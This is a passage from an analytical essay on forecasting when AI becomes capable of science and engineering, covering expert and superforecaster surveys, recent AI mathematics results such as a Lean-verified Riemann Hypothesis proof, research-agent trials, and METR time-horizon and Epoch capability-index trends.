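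At least one of the dates for HLMI and full automation must be wrong by decades, and nothing in the survey shows which. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range instead of a median: a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A plain average of the two 2023 answers would put the chance by 2048 above 30%, so the reanalysis must also combine individual respondents differently. Under the reanalysis, the 2023 answers imply a chance of well below 20% by 2035 and a little under 80% by 2100.

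### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers every month. It also surveys superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

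Its definition is demanding: a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could match good physicists and still fail because it fell short in another occupation, such as law, or because it cost more than five times as much as a physicist. The test is lenient in one respect, since the 10% of tasks that a system may fail could include choosing which problem to work on, which is much of what makes a scientist good.

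The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts gave their dates assuming this happens, so the probability attached to each date has to be multiplied by 80%.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, or about 40% overall by that year.

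The published figures give only an upper limit of 20% for 2035. Spreading the first 25% evenly over 2026 to 2039 gives about 17% by 2035, or 14% overall. A lognormal curve through the 2039 and 2050 points rises more slowly at first and gives 11% overall. Both estimates are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

They are probably too low as well, because they describe one typical expert's uncertainty and leave out disagreement between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that this disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. If the same split holds for the AGI question, the combined curve is wider, and the lognormal estimate for 2035 rises from 11% to about 18%.

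For the AGI question, panelists estimated the probability that half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That agreement could come later than AGI itself, since a system that qualified in 2034 might not convince half of the panel until 2036. An earlier question about agreement among panelists caused confusion. The institute first reported a 23% chance that AI progress to 2030 would match a "rapid" scenario. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, panelists had actually been asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. They could all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still think it nearly impossible that rapid progress will have occurred. The institute corrected its wording.

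The experts' other answers suggest that the strict definition of AGI matters. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society will be at least comparable to that of agriculture, while the figures above imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Means and medians aren't exactly comparable, but many experts apparently think AI could transform the world without outperforming top professionals in every office job. The experts' forecasts are still far more cautious than those of AI company leaders, as Murphy and colleagues note, or of the AI Futures Project, which announced in November 2026 that it expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

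### Metaculus and a quick poll

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's AGI questions had median dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The 2032 median means that forecasters give the first general AI system more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, at least three times the probability implied by the panel's numbers. Some of the difference must be because the Metaculus tests set a lower bar for reasoning than the panel's definition and don't require AI to outperform top professionals. Some may also be because people who choose to forecast AI in their spare time expect it sooner than others do, and there is no way to separate the two effects.

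Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 authors of AI papers and preprints in early October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report from Playtech, says that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% expected it in three to five years. In total, about two thirds thought AGI would exist by 2031. The sample is small, so I would put little weight on the exact percentages, and those who think AGI already exists are clearly not using a definition close to the panel's.

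### Too late or too early?

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

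The 2026 panel made a similar mistake, which became apparent within weeks. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had already documented that model in April, so part of the experts' error was failing to allow for a model that existed but that METR had not yet listed. Their longer-term forecast is harder to excuse, because they expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, which allows more than three years for less than one and a half further doublings. Superforecasters expected them by 2028.

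Superforecasters have also moved their AGI dates much earlier. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050, and a separate group at the forecasting company Good Judgment gave 12% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* Forecasts from the panel's superforecasters now imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions of AGI differ, but probably not by enough to explain a near doubling.

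Forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now. The researchers surveyed in the AI Impacts series moved their HLMI date earlier by thirteen years and then by another five. If their views have kept moving at the more recent pace, a survey in December 2026 would give a date around 2033. That is a guess based on two revisions, but it suggests that the latest survey's date of 2042 is out of date even as a record of what researchers think.

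Older forecasts, by contrast, were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but this counts only slightly against them, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten.

A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores may still be right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups forecast 2025 about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away, disagree less about benchmark scores than about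 what follows from them. The panel's misses are therefore a reason to move its dates earlier, but by less than the size of the misses suggests.

### Whether respondents allowed for feedback

If respondents already expect AI to speed up AI research, their dates include that effect, and moving the dates earlier to account for it counts it twice. The AI Impacts questions about HLMI and full automation don't mention this feedback. Separate questions do, but they cover what happens after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent thought there was an about even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. According to that argument, AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median probability of explosive progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. All three medians were the same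 in 2016 and 2022.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the date for full automation. If HLMI arrives in 2047 and explosive progress probably follows by 2077, it is strange to expect the last occupations to be automated only in 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents imagine two generations in which machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people while the world stays normal. Most likely they didn't imagine it at all, and their full-automation date doesn't account for AI speeding up its own development.

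The HLMI date is harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues also asked, for each input to AI progress, how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of that input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. Someone who holds that view could take feedback into account and still expect little from it, because AI systems that do research would mainly add researcher effort, which they think is among the inputs that matter least.

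Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are certainly familiar with the idea that AI could speed up its own development. The institute devoted an earlier survey round to it, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and in spring 2026 it asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The panel's median of 2050 probably accounts for some of this effect, though not much.

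A pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* measured the expectation more directly. Experts in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress that would once have taken six years could be compressed into two, a threefold speed-up. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms humans on month-long research projects. Treated as one person's probabilities, the 8% and the 18% imply at most a 44% chance of AI that good at research, since 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. Even assuming such AI, superforecasters thought a threefold speed-up unlikely. A reader who finds strong evidence for such a speed-up would therefore have good reason to move the superforecasters' AGI dates earlier, with little danger of counting the same effect twice.

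## How AI performs on scientific and engineering work today

Tests on scientific work directly measure some of the gap between today's AI and AI capable of science and engineering, while surveys record what people believe about that gap. No single test covers much of it.

In early 2021 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that people could no longer say what separated AI from AGI. Fifteen years earlier, they had explained why AGI was far off by listing things that machines couldn't do, such as recognising images, playing Go or writing simple programs. Machines had since done nearly all of them. Soares wrote that the remaining gap was "made mostly of intangibles", in a passage that Bensinger quotes in his essay for MIRI. He expected people to reply that AI still couldn't program well or prove theorems, but he thought that a system able to do those things *well* would be "a hair's breadth away from full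 AGI already".

He would not have been shocked to hear that some group was very close to AGI, but he thought the news could come in two years or in twenty. Being unable to name the remaining obstacles is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't show that few remain.

Soares's remark about theorem proving is bolder, and it can now be tested because AI has become very good at proving theorems. If he was right, STEM-capable AI should be close, and a long delay would mean that proving theorems takes less general ability than he supposed.

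### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't explain much of the rise, since even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, the best model at launch still failed nearly all of the sound ones.

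The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers. Open problems are closer to research, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 of them. Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of the questions posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. From the 652 still open, he picked those he considered the most interesting and difficult. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it.

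Each model gets one attempt at each problem and may spend at most $300 and 72 hours on it. It has no internet access and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the four other models solved none.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different scaffolds, which raised the number of problems solved to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra solved one of the five problems in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but 172 attempts at the unsolved problems all failed. Success therefore depends much more on the problem than on luck, and more attempts of this size would probably solve few additional problems.

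The low score partly reflects the requirement to use Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The argument took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

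By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. The limit of $300 a problem did not apply to those efforts, so 2 and 17 are not scores on the same test. But a quarter of the problems, which an expert had chosen for their difficulty, were solved within three months.

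#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it had not made public. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000 per result.

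OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed rate of full solution is about 6%. The model may have solved more, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders can't tell how hard the 4,000 problems were without a list of the ones the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

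About 42% of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Within four days OpenAI had repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, with some serious errors among those that lack a Lean proof.

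Mathematicians disagree about how well the papers are written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

#### The Riemann Hypothesis

One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann Hypothesis (RH), proposed in 1859, holds that every zero of the relevant kind has a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude only a thin region next to the line where the real part is 1, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari,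 who called the new bound a result "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

Six weeks later the full hypothesis followed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

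1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all of them, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

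Understanding the argument will take longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Alpöge admitted to publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

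According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If that is accurate, AI can do much of the hardest technical work in a landmark proof. It is unknown whether Claude would have chosen the same approach without an expert's guidance.

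#### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement people care about. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

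A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics, is harder to settle because it concerns what a result is worth, which a proof checker cannot determine. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved that the theory exists, which is one part of another prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that, under the problem's official description, this weak kind of existence does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory.

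A proof checker also does not choose the questions. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the problems in the October release, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. According to Infobae, they suspect that the model posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about it. If the mathematicians are right, AI already generates some research questions worth answering. But a good scientist deciding how to spend the next three years needs much more judgement than a system that can try thousands of questions at a few hundred dollars each and whose owner publishes the best results.

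The mathematics was not routine, however. The unit-distance disproof drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days people had used related techniques to solve other problems, according to Quanta Magazine. The better reason for caution about other sciences is that few have a test as easy to run and as reliable as a proof checker. Developers can use a proof checker to score a model in training, and the model can use it to discard its own mistakes.

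### Laboratory science

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. *The New York Times* then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the discovery was Claude's. A research group in Copenhagen told the newspaper they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude.

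If that account is right, we can't conclude from the case that Claude made the discovery independently. Claude may have identified something in the findings that the group had missed, or it may have stated a conclusion the group had nearly established. Determining which happened would require a full record of what the scientists gave Claude and when.

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said the company's model had solved a preliminary problem by totally different means. Who had the idea doesn't affect the proof's validity, but it matters to forecasters because an AI that can finish a human's idea is further from STEM-capable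 than one that has the idea itself.

A controlled trial avoids this difficulty by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. The largest public one in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of practical tasks with or without LLMs. The trial was preregistered, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. Of the novices with LLMs, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

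LLMs had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but this does not ensure that they can help a beginner in the lab. A written test includes the relevant facts and a clear question, whereas a beginner whose cells have died may not know which details to mention, and may carry out the next step badly even with perfect advice.

However, this is weak evidence that LLMs are useless in a laboratory. Each group had about 76 people, and four succeeded with LLMs compared with five without. Even if LLMs had doubled the success rate, from five people to ten, the difference would have been small enough to arise by chance. The models also date from mid-2025, before most of the mathematical results above, and no comparable trial of newer models seems to have appeared.

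The trial measured how well a chatbot can coach a beginner, which is quite far from the ability to do science. An experienced technician would describe problems better and carry out instructions more reliably, and a robotic laboratory would carry them out without human hands. Since STEM-capable AI may rely on a technician, the result is mainly relevant as evidence of how well AI can work out from incomplete reports why an experiment failed.

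### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing the whole job of research. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an AI agent, a model with software that lets it work for long periods without supervision. The agent could not look up the human results because they were not yet public. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing them for the conference.

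Researchers had earlier submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. This result is hard to interpret because peer review at AI conferences is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

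The first question was about the personas an LLM can adopt and how far its developers can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is being used on data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments and six days to finish. It could search the web, delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to AI reviewers.

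The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, wrote the code, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the fault and fixed it. The human team patched a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer prose. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, including whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Eleven answered that question, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck.

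Both papers failed as research. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. They did praise the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the ones the human authors had started with, and a few minor findings of interest.

The agents went wrong after forming their first hypotheses. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a handful of statistical signals on limited data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A careful researcher would have asked whether the test was large enough to detect an effect before giving up on the idea.

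The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running the new experiments or trying the new approach that the reviews called for. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the result.

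The agents' honesty was better than their judgement. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents dropped their attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. It seems unlikely that removing these biases would have turned such clear rejections into acceptances. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a capable doctoral student given six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection, though the student would probably not have stopped exploring after five hours.

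The failures might be easier to fix than they look. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

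This study doesn't refute Soares's claim about theorem proving, because the agents that failed at research were not the best theorem provers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got similar failures, but that model also solved none of the 68 Erdős problems. No comparable test seems to exist for the model behind the 722 manuscripts, or for the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann Hypothesis. If those systems also abandon good ideas after one small experiment, an AI can be excellent at proving theorems and still be far from general scientific ability. If they don't, a forecaster should expect STEM-capable AI well before 2035.

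| Part of scientific work | Best evidence | Compared with capable human scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a posed problem | A verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, with a human steering; 2 of 68 Erdős problems solved alone on a small budget | At or above their level on some problems in mathematics; much less clear in sciences without cheap checks |
| Choosing problems | Suspicions that OpenAI's model posed some of its own questions; sensible first hypotheses in the study by Kirgis and colleagues | Probably below, with little direct evidence |
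| Running experiments | Hundreds of computer experiments completed by the agents of Kirgis and colleagues | About equal on a computer; unmeasured in a laboratory |
| Judging results | Premature conclusions and poor use of criticism in the same study | Clearly below in mid-2026 |
| Physical work | No measurable benefit to novices from mid-2025 models | Far below without human hands, but not required for STEM-capable AI |

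## Extrapolating measured trends

Scores on scientific tasks show how AI performs at one moment. Forecasting a date requires a measure that researchers have applied to many models over several years. Two such measures dominate the debate: METR's time horizon, the measure of task length that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel tried to forecast, and Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from dozens of tests. If either keeps rising at its recent pace, AI will handle very long tasks well before 2035. People disagree about whether these measures track the abilities science requires and how long the recent pace can last.

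### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first times how long people take to do the tasks. These people are paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model then attempts the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt. METR plots the model's success rate against task length and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

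If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)ᵝ has to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a β of about 0.58, and on that curve a 95% chance of success requires tasks of about two minutes.

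In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low and arbitrary bar, since the main weakness of these models is unreliability. He is right that a tool that fails half the time is often useless, but the choice of bar matters less for a forecast if horizons at all success rates grow at the same pace. In that case, requiring 80% success would delay the predicted date by a fixed amount, the time it takes horizons to double about three and a half times, since Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is eleven times its 80% horizon.

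### The series and its doubling time

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
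| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent models have improved faster. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in fourteen months, doubling about every three and a half months.

The measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of existing models. METR (2026) reports that this reduced the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the measured growth between them became faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines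 Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters settled on longer doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that the seven-month pace will probably return in 2026 or 2027. The post attributes much of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny part of the cost of training. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can do ten times as much by raising the budget 9%, but if reinforcement learning already takes half the budget, the same increase requires a budget five and a half times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total spending on computing.

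The fast pace had not ended by spring 2026, at least on METR's tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', and some readers of the post thought the 80% horizons had already returned to the slower line. Less than six months later, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was just over three hours, about seven times as long.

### Why the measurement has reached its ceiling

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit, and METR's 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection of tasks as "nearly saturated". The interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR does not seem to have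 published a set of longer tasks or a horizon for GPT-6 Astra since then.

METR has also tried a different measure, the *expenditure horizon*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

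Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, which pays for about 22 hours of work at METR's assumed $150 an hour. That is close to what would be expected from the time horizons, even though this problem has no fixed solution. But the comparison covers only one problem, and METR calls its estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain.

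### From sixteen hours to a working year

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach it. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times the 16-hour horizon and takes 7 doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of three hours adds a little over two doublings to each count.

| Starting point in May 2026 | Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
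|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 4 months | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3 hours at 80% success | 4 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 hours at 80% success | 7 months | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

The dates depend less on the uncertain starting point than on the doubling time. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon were 55 hours, the top of METR's interval, the dates in the first row would be about seven months earlier. The 80% horizon would fall short of a working year at the end of 2035 only if the doubling time averaged more than a year, much slower than METR has found over any long period.

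An AI with a year-long horizon could still be far from STEM-capable. METR's tasks differ from real work in that they come with a full description and a program that scores the result. Nathan Witkin also points out in *Against the METR graph*, and METR acknowledges, that the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, that few require the worker to economise on a limited resource, and that few punish a mistake. All of them are computer tasks. A scientist has to decide which question deserves a year and when to abandon it, and nobody has a program that scores those decisions. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble with such decisions, giving up on ideas after a few hours of work.

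METR's task times also reflect how long capable outsiders take. METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It estimated that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes a newcomer a working year could take an expert as little as five weeks.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect the horizon to grow ever faster, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader replied that skill doesn't carry over this way in people, since a junior programmer who can finish a multiweek feature can't necessarily guide a project with a million lines of code. The example is persuasive for projects that require new kinds of judgement, but less so for those that only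 require more of the same work.

An AI may not need a year-long horizon either. Scientists divide most long projects into parts, and an AI with a one-month horizon and good notes might do the parts one after another. The dates in the table are best read as estimates of when the length of a well-specified computer task will stop being the main obstacle. If choosing problems and judging results prove harder to automate, STEM-capable AI will come later than these dates.

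### The capabilities index

Any one test soon becomes too easy for AI models, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many tests, 37 by Todd's count in spring 2026, into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which lets it compare models that have not taken all the same tests. The size of a point on the scale is set by convention.

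Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An overall score can therefore rise quickly because of one subject, and there is no set score at which a model becomes STEM-capable.

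The best score among public models has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's own index has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

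Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. This suggests that the fast pace continued after METR's tasks became too easy to measure it. However, this evidence is not independent of METR's measurements, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

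Such conversions can also be inaccurate. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, roughly twice what METR later measured.

### Shorter horizons on real work

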